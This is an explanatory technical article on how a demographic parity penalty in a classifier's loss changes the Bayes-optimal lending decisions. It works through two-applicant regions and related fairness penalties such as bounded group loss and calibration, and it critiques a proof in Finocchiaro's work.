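# How adding a demographic parity penalty to a classifier's loss changes the decision rule it learns

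## The Bayes rule, the parity gap and the penalised objective

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two categories. When the cases are people, one category is often much better for them, such as being granted a loan or offered an interview. Developers usually look for the rule with the smallest loss, a number that rises with the rule's mistakes. A rule found this way can favour one group of people far more often than another. One common response is to add a penalty to the loss that rises with the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. When the rates are equal, the rule satisfies demographic parity and the penalty is zero.

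Adding the penalty changes which decisions are best, even for a decision-maker who knows every relevant probability exactly. A lender who cares only about accuracy can decide each application separately, but with the penalty, whether one applicant should get a loan can depend on how likely the other applicants are to repay.

### Predicted probabilities and the Bayes rule

A lender has to decide which loan applications to approve. Each applicant would either repay a loan (a positive outcome) or default. The lender does not know which, but knows the probability of repayment given the information in the application, such as income and education. This predicted probability is written p for a listed person and η(x) for anyone with features x. The lender's decision is the treatment, t, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

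The simplest loss is the 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for every mistake and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to be mistaken, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Since the outcome lies in the future, the lender works with the expected loss, the probability of a mistake:

- a loan has expected loss 1 − p;
- a refusal has expected loss p.

The Bayes rule is to make the loan when 1 − p < p, that is, when p > 1/2. At p = 1/2, the two treatments have the same expected loss. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) note in their statement of the rule, in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, that any choice is then optimal.

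Lenders rarely regard the two mistakes as equally bad, because a default can wipe out the interest from several good loans. Let a default cost c and a wrongly refused applicant cost 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then c(1 − p) for a loan and (1 − c)p for a refusal, so lending has the lower expected loss when p > c. If a default costs four times as much as a wrongly refused applicant, c is 0.8 and the lender should require at least an 80% chance of repayment. Menon and Williamson (2017) use this general version in *The cost of fairness in classification* and credit it to a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan. The examples below keep c at 1/2.

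Different losses lead to different optimal reports from the same probability. Expected squared loss is smallest when the report equals the probability p, while expected 0–1 loss is smallest when the report is the more likely outcome. The property that a loss *elicits* is the function that maps each probability to the optimal report. Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, applies this idea to fairness penalties. This approach separates the reports that are optimal under a loss from those that a particular model learns. But it assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to give each person the optimal report, whereas an actual lender has to estimate the probabilities from past data and may use a model without that flexibility.

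### The parity gap

Suppose eight people apply, four from group a and four from group b. The groups' shares of the population, π_a and π_b, are then both 1/2.

| Applicant | Group | p | Treatment under the Bayes rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| a2 | a | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| a3 | a | 0.65 | 1 | 0.35 |
| a4 | a | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| b1 | b | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |
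| b2 | b | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| b3 | b | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| b4 | b | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The expected losses add up to 2.30, an average of 0.2875 per applicant. No other set of decisions has a lower average. But three of the four applicants in group a get a loan, compared with one of the four in group b. The parity gap is the absolute difference between those rates, |3/4 − 1/4| = 0.5.

Demographic parity requires the gap to be zero, so that both groups have the same chance of a favourable decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*. The signed difference in rates, which shows which group has the higher rate, is called the mean difference score, the Calders–Verwer score or demographic disparity.

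The gap depends only on how many people in each group get a loan. Lending to b4, who will probably default, narrows it by 0.25. So does lending to b2, who has nearly an even chance of repaying, or refusing a3. Dwork and colleagues criticised this weakness, because a decision-maker can satisfy parity while treating individuals in plainly unfair ways, for example by deliberately picking the wrong members of the disadvantaged group. The gap alone offers no protection against this, but combining it with a loss offers some, since a lender who also minimises expected mistakes would choose b2 over b4.

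### Putting the gap into the loss

Finocchiaro's objective combines the two quantities with a penalty weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × parity gap.

The penalised rule is the set of treatments that minimises the penalised objective. At λ = 0 it is the Bayes rule. At λ = 1 the objective contains only the gap, so refusing everybody is as good as lending to everybody, since both make the gap zero.

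Dividing the whole expression by 1 − λ does not change which treatments minimise it, and it leaves a form that is easier to calculate with:

average loss + w × parity gap, where w = λ/(1 − λ).

With relative weight w, one unit of the gap counts as much in the objective as w units of average loss. A λ of 0.1 gives a w of about 0.11, a λ of 0.5 gives 1, and a λ of 0.9 gives 9.

We compare three sets of decisions for the eight applicants: the Bayes treatments, the Bayes treatments plus a loan for b2, and the Bayes treatments plus loans for b2 and b3.

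| Loans go to | Average loss | Gap | Objective at λ = 0.02 | at λ = 0.05 | at λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, b1 | 0.2875 | 0.50 | **0.2918** | 0.2981 | 0.3088 |
| the same and b2 | 0.3000 | 0.25 | 0.2990 | **0.2975** | 0.2950 |
| the same, b2 and b3 | 0.3250 | 0 | 0.3185 | 0.3088 | **0.2925** |

Each row is the best choice at one of the weights. A loan to b2 raises the total expected loss by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the average by 0.0125, while narrowing the gap by 0.25. It therefore lowers the penalised objective when 0.25w > 0.0125, or w > 0.05. A further loan to b3 raises the average loss by 0.025 for the same narrowing, so it lowers the objective when w > 0.10. Refusing a3 instead would raise the average loss by 0.0375, so it is not the best choice at any of these weights.

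The meaning of λ and the scale of the fairness weight vary between papers. Menon and Williamson minimise a risk *minus* λ times a fairness measure (theirs is larger for fairer rules), and their λ has no upper limit. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) leaves the loss at full weight and adds two gaps with weights d₁ and d₂, which therefore behave like w. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) uses η, which elsewhere stands for a probability, as the fairness weight, and λ as the weight of an ordinary penalty against overfitting. Code that sums the loss over m applicants instead of averaging it needs a gap weight of m × w to produce the same decisions.

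### Why the treatments have to be chosen together

The average loss is a sum with one term per applicant, so the lender can minimise it one applicant at a time. The signed difference in rates also splits up by applicant, because each loan in group a adds 1/4 to it and each loan in group b subtracts 1/4, whatever happens to anyone else. The absolute value of that difference does not split up this way, because the effect of one loan on it depends on the other loans.

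The parity gap cannot be written as a sum of one term per applicant. Consider two applicants, one from each group. If both or neither get a loan, the gap is 0. If exactly one does, the gap is 1. If the gap were a sum of one term for each applicant, the gaps for "both" and "neither" would add up to the same total as the gaps for "only the first" and "only the second", because each total would contain the same four terms. But the first total is 0 and the second is 2.

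In the lending table, this affects b2. At λ = 0.05 she gets a loan because group b has the lower approval rate and approving her narrows the gap. If b3 and b4 had each had a repayment probability of 0.80, the Bayes rule would have approved three of four applicants in each group. The gap would then be zero, and a loan to b2 would open one. She would be refused at every λ below 1, even though her income, history and repayment probability of 0.45 were unchanged.

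Finocchiaro concludes that the optimisation has to run over the whole list of treatments at once, whereas an ordinary loss can be analysed one person at a time. For eight applicants there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists. The problem is much easier than that number suggests, because within a group the lender should always prefer the applicant more likely to repay, and in a large population the joint choice reduces to choosing one threshold for each group. This assumes a group-aware rule, which may use group membership when making a decision. A group-blind rule may use it only in training, so two applicants with identical features must receive the same treatment even if they belong to different groups.

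### Penalties, constraints and other places to intervene

A lender could also set a limit on the gap. This hard-constraint version of the problem, which Zeng and colleagues study, minimises the loss among all rules whose gap is at most some tolerance δ. With δ = 0, the lender must close the gap however many extra mistakes that takes. With a penalty, the lender will leave a gap open at a given λ if closing it would reduce accuracy too much.

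Penalising the parity gap is closely related to capping it. Any rule that minimises the penalised objective also has the lowest loss among rules with no larger gap, because a rule with lower loss and no larger gap would also have a lower objective. In the other direction, Menon and Williamson use Lagrange multipliers to connect constraints to penalties. Their setting allows randomised decisions, and the correspondence can fail for plain yes-or-no decisions on a short list.

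A lender has three applicants, one from group a with p = 0.65 and two from group b with p = 0.40 each. If the lender must keep the gap at or below 0.5, it approves the first applicant and one of the other two. No penalty weight w leads to that choice, because it has a lower penalised loss than the Bayes decisions only if w is above 0.13, and a lower penalised loss than refusing everyone only if w is below 0.07. As w rises, the penalised rule therefore jumps from a gap of 1 to a gap of 0.

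Penalties are attractive partly for computational reasons. Standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps, minimise a single number, and Finocchiaro notes that they often soften a constraint into a penalty for that reason. The parity gap is still poorly suited to these methods because it counts decisions and so changes in jumps. Developers therefore train with a surrogate, a smooth function used in place of the gap.

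Changing the loss is called in-processing. In pre-processing, the developer changes the training data and then trains a model in the usual way. Kamiran and Calders, for example, start from discriminatory input data and look for a classifier that will not discriminate in future, and one of Zeng and colleagues' methods resamples the data to change the proportions of each combination of group and label. In post-processing, the developer trains an ordinary model and then adjusts its scores or cut-offs. These terms describe where the developer intervenes, and the three approaches can lead to the same decisions. Zeng and colleagues designed one method of each kind to aim at the same optimal rule.

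### Where the penalty came from

Researchers measured the parity gap before anyone used it as a penalty. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) wanted classifiers whose decisions were independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender, because discrimination might already have shaped the recorded labels. Their census example, as Kamishima and colleagues retell it, shows why a measurement was needed. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a difference of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, widened the difference to about 0.34 in its predictions. Removing gender from the data reduced it only to 0.28, since other features carried much of the same information.

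Calders and Verwer did not put that difference into a loss. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, describe the most successful of their three methods, which is a form of post-processing. It in effect fits a separate model for each group, then shifts the model's counts of favourable and unfavourable outcomes in small steps until the difference is close to zero. Dwork and colleagues used a hard constraint, minimising a loss subject to the condition that similar people face similar chances of each outcome.

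In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues added a fairness term to the logistic regression loss. The term was mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the sensitive attribute. For yes-or-no decisions, it is zero exactly when the parity gap is zero, but the two grow differently away from zero. Bechavod and Ligett, who cite earlier work by Kamishima's team as an inspiration, proposed an objective much closer to the one above. It adds to the 0–1 loss the absolute differences between groups in two error rates, how often actual negatives receive a positive prediction and how often actual positives receive a negative one. They noted that ordinary regularisation penalises a complicated model regardless of the data, whereas their penalty depends on the data and applies to whole groups. Finocchiaro's 2024 objective has the same form but uses the difference in positive-decision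 rates instead of error rates.

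## The complete solution for two people from two groups

With two applicants there are four possible sets of decisions, so a lender can find the full penalised rule by comparing four numbers. Applicant 1 belongs to group a and applicant 2 to group b. As before, the parity gap is 0 if both applicants get the same decision and 1 if they don't.

Finocchiaro uses this case to build intuition for larger ones. Finocchiaro's workshop slides, *Visualizing our values* (2023), illustrate the same case as decisions to accept or reject loans.

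### The four losses

Let (1, 0) mean that applicant 1 gets a loan and applicant 2 is refused, and likewise for the other pairs. The lender averages the two expected 0–1 losses (1 − p for a loan, p for a refusal) and adds w if the treatments differ.

| Treatments | Average loss | Gap | Average loss + w × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 | 0 | 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 |
| (1, 0) | (1 − p₁ + p₂)/2 | 1 | (1 − p₁ + p₂)/2 + w |
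| (0, 1) | (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2 | 1 | (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2 + w |
| (0, 0) | (p₁ + p₂)/2 | 0 | (p₁ + p₂)/2 |

Finocchiaro's four expressions are these multiplied by 1 − λ.

If exactly one applicant is to get a loan, it should be the one more likely to repay. Suppose that is applicant 1. (If it is applicant 2, the same argument works with the names swapped.) Starting from (1, 0), the lender can close the gap in two ways:

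- refuse applicant 1 as well, which raises the average loss by p₁ − 1/2;
- lend to applicant 2 as well, which raises the average loss by 1/2 − p₂.

Either step saves w. Different treatment is therefore optimal only if neither step costs less than it saves, that is, if

p₁ ≥ 1/2 + w and p₂ ≤ 1/2 − w.

If either condition fails, the lender should treat both applicants alike, which leaves the first and last rows of the table. Lending to both has the lower loss if p₁ + p₂ > 1, and refusing both does if p₁ + p₂ < 1. On the boundaries between these cases, two or more choices tie.

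So when the penalty changes a decision, it changes the one for the applicant whose probability is closer to 1/2, where the lender is less sure. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes the same mechanism in larger populations, where changing low-confidence decisions is the way to equalise two groups that reduces accuracy least.

Closing the gap lowers the penalty by exactly w, so the lender never accepts a rise of more than w in the average loss to close it.

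The penalty can change the decisions for two applicants only from different to equal. If the Bayes rule already gives both the same decision, that decision has the lowest average loss and no gap, so no penalty weight can make another choice better. If the penalised rule gives them different decisions, those decisions are best even with the penalty, so they are also best without it, and the Bayes rule makes the same ones. Finocchiaro proves versions of both statements for populations of any size.

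### The regions of the unit square

Every pair of applicants corresponds to a point in a square, with p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₂ on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The Bayes rule divides the square into quarters. The lender approves both applicants in the upper right quarter, refuses both in the lower left, and approves only one in each of the other two.

With a penalty, the quarter in which only applicant 1 gets a loan shrinks to a square with sides of length 1/2 − w in the lower right corner of the large square. The quarter in which only applicant 2 gets a loan shrinks to a square of the same size in the upper left corner. The diagonal p₁ + p₂ = 1 divides the remaining area between the inner corners of the two small squares. In that area, the lender approves both applicants above the diagonal and refuses both below it.

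The two small squares have a combined area of 2(1/2 − w)², so the share of the large square with equal treatment is

1 − 2(1/2 − w)².

| λ | w | Different treatment needs one p of at least | and the other of at most | Share with equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 69.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 99.0% |
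| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

These shares are areas, so they would match the proportions of real pairs of applicants only if every combination of probabilities were equally common, which is unlikely for any lender.

At λ = 1/3, treating the two applicants differently can at best tie with treating them the same, and only if one is certain to repay and the other is certain to default. For any λ from 1/3 up to but not including 1, the rule is to lend to both if p₁ + p₂ > 1 and otherwise refuse both. For example, if one applicant has a 95% chance of repaying and the other has a 2% chance, the lender refuses both because 0.95 + 0.02 is less than 1. The average loss rises from 0.035 under the Bayes rule to 0.485.

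Anyone who takes the formulas from Finocchiaro's paper should correct them first. The inequalities printed for (0, 0) are really those for (1, 1), and the last of them has its sign reversed: it reads p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, but lending to both requires p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1. The matrix that summarises the region is wrong too. In terms of λ, the correct conditions are:

- (1, 1) is optimal if p₁ and p₂ are both at least (1 − 3λ)/(2(1 − λ)) and p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1;
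- (0, 0) is optimal if p₁ and p₂ are both at most (1 + λ)/(2(1 − λ)) and p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

The two fractions are 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w. The misprint is clear at λ = 0.2, where the printed inequalities would rule out refusing two applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying. Equal treatment fills the square from λ = 1/3 onward, because the first fraction, which the paper derives correctly, reaches zero there. Finocchiaro instead writes that equal treatment grows to fill the square as λ approaches 1.

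All the boundaries are straight because each of the four losses is a linear function of p₁ and p₂. The rule also has a geometric form. The coordinates of each corner of the large square are a pair of treatments, and the rule chooses the corner with the smallest squared distance from the point (p₁, p₂), after 2w is added to the squared distances for (1, 0) and (0, 1). This works because, for treatments of 0 or 1, the squared distance differs from twice the average loss by the same amount at all four corners. With no penalty, the rule picks the nearest corner, which means rounding each probability to 0 or 1.

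Mathematicians call a division of space like this a power diagram. Each region contains the points for which one site has the smallest squared distance, after subtracting a constant that can vary from site to site. (Adding 2w at two corners gives the same regions as subtracting 2w at the other two.) Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017) explain in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* that, when there is a finite list of possible reports, some loss elicits a given property exactly when the regions of probabilities that share a report form a power diagram.

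### An applicant's decision can depend on the other's probability

Suppose λ = 0.2, so the penalised loss is 0.8 × average loss + 0.2 × gap, and applicant 1 has a 70% chance of repaying. The table gives the losses when applicant 2's chance is 25% and when it is 35%.

| Treatments | Average loss, p₂ = 0.25 | Penalised loss, p₂ = 0.25 | Average loss, p₂ = 0.35 | Penalised loss, p₂ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
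| (1, 1) | 0.525 | 0.42 | 0.475 | **0.38** |
| (1, 0) | **0.275** | 0.42 | **0.325** | 0.46 |
| (0, 1) | 0.725 | 0.78 | 0.675 | 0.74 |
| (0, 0) | 0.475 | **0.38** | 0.525 | 0.42 |

Under the Bayes rule, the lender gives a loan only to applicant 1 in both cases. Under the penalised rule, the lender refuses both applicants in the first case and lends to both in the second. The decision for applicant 1 therefore changes, although nothing about applicant 1 has. The switch comes at p₂ = 0.30, where the two probabilities add up to 1 and lending to both has the same penalised loss as refusing both, 0.40. Near that point, a tiny change in applicant 2's probability can move the lender from no loans to two.

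The Bayes rule has a fixed cut-off of 1/2. Under the penalised rule, applicant 1's cut-off is 1 − p₂, kept between 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w. At λ = 0.2, these limits are 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant with a probability above 0.75 always gets a loan, and one with a probability below 0.25 never does. Between these limits, the decision also depends on the other applicant's probability.

A higher p₂ lowers the cut-off for applicant 1, so a stronger applicant in the other group can only help applicant 1. By contrast, in the example with eight applicants, b2 lost her loan when members of her own group became stronger.

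The cut-off is so sensitive here because each group has only one person. In a large population, one applicant has almost no effect on it, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) concludes that the best trade-offs tend to produce a separate threshold for each group. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also describes the optimal fair rule as the Bayes rule with an adjusted threshold.

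Some systems, however, decide small sets of cases jointly. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) presents a method that limits the gap within each batch of cases that a model processes together. In tests on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the smallest batch contained 14 cases, equal to the number of protected groups. With batches that small, the decision in one case may well depend on which other cases share its batch. The method uses a limit instead of a penalty, but the dependence arises in the same way.

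The dependence also changes the effect of errors in the lender's estimated probabilities. Finocchiaro notes in the slides that predictions can be somewhat wrong without doing harm if they lead to the right treatments. An error about applicant 2 can affect only applicant 2 under the Bayes rule, but it can affect both applicants under the penalised rule. If applicant 2's true probability is 0.25 and the lender estimates it as 0.35, the lender will approve both applicants when it should have refused both, which raises the true penalised loss from 0.38 to 0.42. Applicant 1 gets a loan because the lender misjudged applicant 2, and an error in the opposite direction would have led the lender to refuse applicant 1.

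### Closing the gap by refusing both

When p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.25, applicant 2 gets no loan with or without the penalty. The penalty only takes away applicant 1's loan, so neither applicant gains from the equal treatment.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for equality that comes from making a better-off group worse off. They explain that demographic parity requires equal rates but allows the common rate to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In a larger population, the lender would usually close the gap by making more loans in one group and fewer in the other. With one person per group, the only equal rates are 0% and 100%, so the lender has to close the gap by changing only one group's rate.

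At λ = 0.2, the penalty changes the decisions in 37.5% of the square. It adds a loan in half of that area and removes one in the other half. The split is even because the 0–1 loss gives the same weight to a bad loan and a wrong refusal, and the gap is zero whether both applicants are approved or both are refused. A lender whose applicants mostly have low probabilities of repayment would have more pairs below the diagonal, where the penalised rule refuses both.

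The same risk arises outside lending. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the disparity that its compliance metrics measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The evaluation cites earlier simulations in which fairness interventions in ad delivery carried this risk unless they required that the total number of ad impressions not fall.

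A similar condition for the lender would require the penalised rule to make at least as many loans as the Bayes rule. This removes (0, 0) from the options whenever the Bayes rule would approve one applicant. The lender then approves the stronger applicant in every such case, and also approves the other if that applicant's probability is above 1/2 − w. For p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.25, (1, 1) and (1, 0) tie, each with a penalised loss of 0.42. If p₂ were 0.20, the lender would keep the Bayes decisions and leave the gap open. The condition prevents the lender from rejecting applicant 1 to close the gap, but it leaves open some gaps that the penalty would otherwise have closed.

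### Other losses and unequal error costs

Finocchiaro notes that the derivation also holds for squared loss, hinge loss (the usual loss for support vector machines) and many others. If the lender can only choose 0 or 1, squared loss is the same as 0–1 loss, because a mistake has a squared error of 1 and a correct decision has a squared error of 0. With the usual form of hinge loss, where decisions are coded as −1 and 1, a mistake has a loss of 2, so w must be twice as large to give the same regions.

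The regions change when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a default costs 2c and a wrong refusal costs 2(1 − c), so that c = 1/2 gives the ordinary 0–1 loss. Refusing applicant 1 then raises the average loss by p₁ − c, and lending to applicant 2 raises it by c − p₂. The lender treats the applicants differently only if p₁ ≥ c + w and p₂ ≤ c − w. Otherwise, the lender approves both if p₁ + p₂ > 2c and refuses both if the sum is lower.

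A lender that worries more about defaults will therefore start treating both applicants the same at a smaller penalty. With c = 0.8, the first condition requires p₁ to be at least 0.8 + w, which is impossible once w exceeds 0.2, that is, once λ exceeds 1/6. At λ = 0.2, this lender never treats the two applicants differently. If their repayment probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, it refuses both, because the sum of 1.55 is below 1.6. The Bayes rule with the same error costs would approve the first.

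## Which fairness penalties leave the Bayes rule unchanged

The demographic parity penalty changes some of the lender's decisions about two applicants but not others. Some other fairness penalties never change a decision, however heavily the lender weights them, provided the lender knows every probability and can freely choose how to treat each applicant.

### When two rules count as the same

*An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2019) defines a property as a function from probabilities to sets of optimal reports, which allows for ties such as the one at p = 1/2. A property can also have more than two possible reports. For example, a lender in Finocchiaro's slides rejects applicants below 1/2, rejects those between 1/2 and 3/4 but offers them a faster reapplication, and accepts the rest.

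For a whole population, a report is a list with one treatment per person. With the groups fixed, each set of probabilities has three kinds of optimal list:

- the Bayes lists, which minimise the average loss;
- the lists that minimise the penalty alone;
- the penalised lists, which minimise the weighted sum of the two.

Finocchiaro calls the penalised and unpenalised rules equivalent if they have the same optimal lists for every possible set of probabilities, so a single exception rules out equivalence. A penalty may fail this strict standard without changing any decision for the people who actually apply. For example, two applicants with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 both get loans at any λ below 1.

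### Theorem 1 and the parity gap

Finocchiaro's Theorem 1 gives a condition for equivalence at any λ strictly between 0 and 1. It has two halves:

1. If the penalty alone always has the same optimal lists as the loss, then adding it leaves the Bayes rule unchanged.
2. If adding the penalty leaves the Bayes rule unchanged, then either the penalty alone always has the same optimal lists as the loss, or every list always minimises it (so it has no effect).

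For some penalties, the second half also assumes that each list has a set of probabilities at which it minimises the loss, the penalty and their weighted sum.

The first half is easy to prove. A list that minimises both the loss and the penalty has a lower weighted sum than any list that fails to minimise one of them. The weighted sum therefore has the same optimal lists as the loss.

The parity gap does not meet the condition. It depends only on the treatments, so the same lists of treatments minimise it whatever the probabilities are. These always include lending to everyone and refusing everyone, whereas the Bayes lists change with the probabilities. Finocchiaro correctly concludes that the parity penalty changes the rule, but the argument uses the second half of the theorem, which is incorrect as stated.

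Finocchiaro draws the same conclusion about penalties on differences in error rates. The penalty labelled "false positive rate" compares the expected share of each group's loans that default, which most authors call the false discovery rate. This penalty can make the lender refuse someone whose probability of repaying is slightly above 1/2, and a penalty on false negatives can make the lender approve someone whose probability is slightly below 1/2.

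The slides attribute these changes to the penalties not being additive, meaning that they do not split into one term per person. But an additive penalty can also change the Bayes rule. Suppose the lender penalises the *signed* gap, group a's approval rate minus group b's. This penalty is additive, yet b2, the applicant with a 45% chance of repaying in the earlier example, now gets a loan whenever w > 0.05, whatever the other seven applicants' probabilities are. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a result by Menon and Williamson that helps explain this. Limiting the mean difference between groups is equivalent to subtracting a second classification loss, in which group membership replaces the outcome. The property that the penalty elicits therefore concerns which group a person belongs to, not whether they will repay.

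### Two cases where the parity penalty's effect is predictable

Two results from the two-person case carry over to populations of any size, as Finocchiaro proves.

**Proposition 1.** *If the Bayes treatments have no parity gap, they remain optimal with the penalty.* They have the lowest possible average loss and the lowest possible gap, zero, so no other list can have a lower weighted sum of the two. Finocchiaro applies this to the cases where the lender approves everyone or no one, but it also holds when the lender approves three of four applicants in each group.

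**Proposition 2.** *If the penalised rule treats all of one group and none of the other, those treatments are also optimal without the penalty.* Their gap is 1, the largest possible, so no other list has a larger penalty. A list with a lower average loss would therefore also have a lower weighted sum, which is impossible because the penalised rule minimises that sum. The earlier pair with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25 is a counterexample to the converse.

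With one person in each group, the gap is always 0 or 1, so the two propositions cover every case. The lender still needs the boundaries worked out earlier to find the λ at which a decision changes.

In larger populations the gap can take values in between, and the propositions leave those cases open. The Bayes treatments for the eight applicants have a gap of 0.5. They stay optimal at λ = 0.02 but not at λ = 0.05, and neither proposition predicts this. A simple inequality does cover every population:

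0 ≤ rise in average loss ≤ w × fall in the gap.

Both changes are measured from the Bayes treatments to the penalised ones. The loss cannot fall, because the Bayes treatments already minimise it. The second inequality holds because the penalised treatments' weighted sum is no higher than the Bayes treatments'. The penalty therefore never widens the gap. At λ = 0.05, the loan to b2 raises the average loss by 0.0125, just under the limit of 0.0526 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0132. Both propositions are special cases in which the gap cannot fall.

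### Bounded group loss

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, studied a fairness definition from earlier work that limits how badly a predictor may perform for any group. Under bounded group loss, the developer minimises the overall loss subject to a cap on each group's average loss. Finocchiaro turns the cap into a penalty by adding up the groups' average losses:

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × (average loss in a + average loss in b).

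This is still a sum with one term per person. Each member of a group with population share π has a loss weighted in proportion to 1 − λ + λ/π. At λ = 0.5, the weight is 5.5 for a member of a group with a 10% share and about 1.06 for a member of the other 90%. But multiplying a person's loss by a positive number does not change which treatment minimises it, so everyone keeps the Bayes treatment and the first half of Theorem 1 applies.

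The original cap behaves similarly if the lender can choose each applicant's treatment freely. The Bayes rule minimises the loss in each group separately, so if its loss in some group exceeds the cap, every other rule's loss in that group does too. Among the eight applicants, the Bayes rule's average loss is 0.2375 in group a and 0.3375 in group b, so no rule can meet a cap of 0.30 in group b. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest treating a group loss that stays above the cap as a sign that the developer needs more data on that group or more informative features.

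Requiring *equal* losses does change the rule. Lending to a4, who has only a 30% chance of repaying, equalises the two groups' average losses with the smallest increase in overall loss. It raises group a's average loss from 0.2375 to 0.3375, the same as group b's, which doesn't change. If the lender penalises the difference in average losses instead of the parity gap, lending to a4 becomes the best choice once λ exceeds 1/3. Agarwal and colleagues note that a cap avoids this kind of artificial deterioration.

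### Calibration

Finocchiaro's other example is a penalty that averages |t − p| within each group and adds up the averages. For a loan (t = 1), |t − p| is 1 − p, and for a refusal (t = 0), it is p. These are the expected 0–1 losses, so the penalty is the same as bounded group loss and leaves the Bayes rule unchanged for the same reason.

In the more usual sense of calibration, a score is calibrated by group if, among the members of each group with a given score, the share with a positive outcome equals that score (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018, *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*). Of the people in group b who score 0.7, for example, 70% should repay. Calibrated scores can still be of little use. A lender could give everyone their group's average repayment rate, 0.6625 in group a and 0.4375 in group b, and the scores would be calibrated. With a cut-off of 1/2, the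 lender would then approve all of group a and none of group b.

Predictions other than the true probabilities can also minimise a penalty on miscalibration in this sense. But when the lender adds this penalty to squared loss, the true probabilities remain optimal by the same argument as in Proposition 1, because they minimise squared loss and have no calibration error.

Liu and colleagues also show that, under ordinary training with squared loss, the average calibration error is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. The excess loss is the amount by which a score's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities given features and group. An excess of 0.0001 thus guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.04. But if the groups have different rates of positive outcomes, the difference between their average scores does not disappear as the excess loss shrinks.

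The same conflict arises for yes-or-no decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that one probability cut-off for all groups satisfies a related form of group calibration, and that different cut-offs violate it if some people's probabilities lie between them.

### Why these penalties can still matter

Both of Finocchiaro's penalties that leave the Bayes rule unchanged can still change what a model learns if the model is too simple to make the Bayes decision for every applicant. Suppose 90 applicants from group a each have a 40% chance of repaying, and 10 from group b each have an 80% chance. The Bayes rule approves only the 10 from group b. Now suppose the model cannot distinguish the groups and must treat all 100 applicants alike.

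| Treatment | Loss in a | Loss in b | Average loss | Sum of group losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| Approve all | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The model refuses everyone without a penalty, but approves everyone under the bounded-group-loss penalty once λ exceeds about 0.23. The penalty determines which group the model's errors affect. A better model would not have to trade errors in one group for errors in another, so the penalty would have no effect.

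Finocchiaro describes penalties of this kind as valuing "accuracy as fairness", since they favour the most accurate treatments. In practice, a model can fall short of that accuracy because its form is too restrictive, its features miss something relevant about the groups, or it has too little data. Liu and colleagues give all three as reasons why a trained score may not be calibrated.

### Problems with the second half of the theorem

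Finocchiaro's proof of the second half treats the lowest average loss that any list can achieve as a function of the probabilities. The graph of this function consists of flat pieces, one for each optimal list, with a kink wherever the optimal list changes. The link between slopes and optimal reports comes from *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012). Finocchiaro then assumes that the minimum of the penalised objective has a kink exactly where the minimum loss or the minimum penalty has one.

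The two-person case contradicts this. The minimum average loss has kinks along the lines p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = 1/2. The minimum gap is always zero, so it has none. The penalised minimum should therefore have kinks on the same two lines at every λ, and the boundaries of the Bayes rule should never move. But at λ = 0.2:

- at (0.5, 0.9), the penalised minimum has no kink, because lending to both applicants is optimal on either side of the line;
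- at (0.6, 0.4), it has a kink that neither part has, because the lender switches there between approving both applicants and refusing both.

The mistake is to treat the minimum of a sum as the sum of the minimums. The two are equal only when a single list minimises both parts. For this step, Finocchiaro cites a lemma from the 2019 paper with Frongillo and Waggoner, but it shows only that a loss made of flat pieces has a minimum made of flat pieces. Another lemma in that paper deals with the kinks of weighted sums of *fixed* functions, which is also a different problem.

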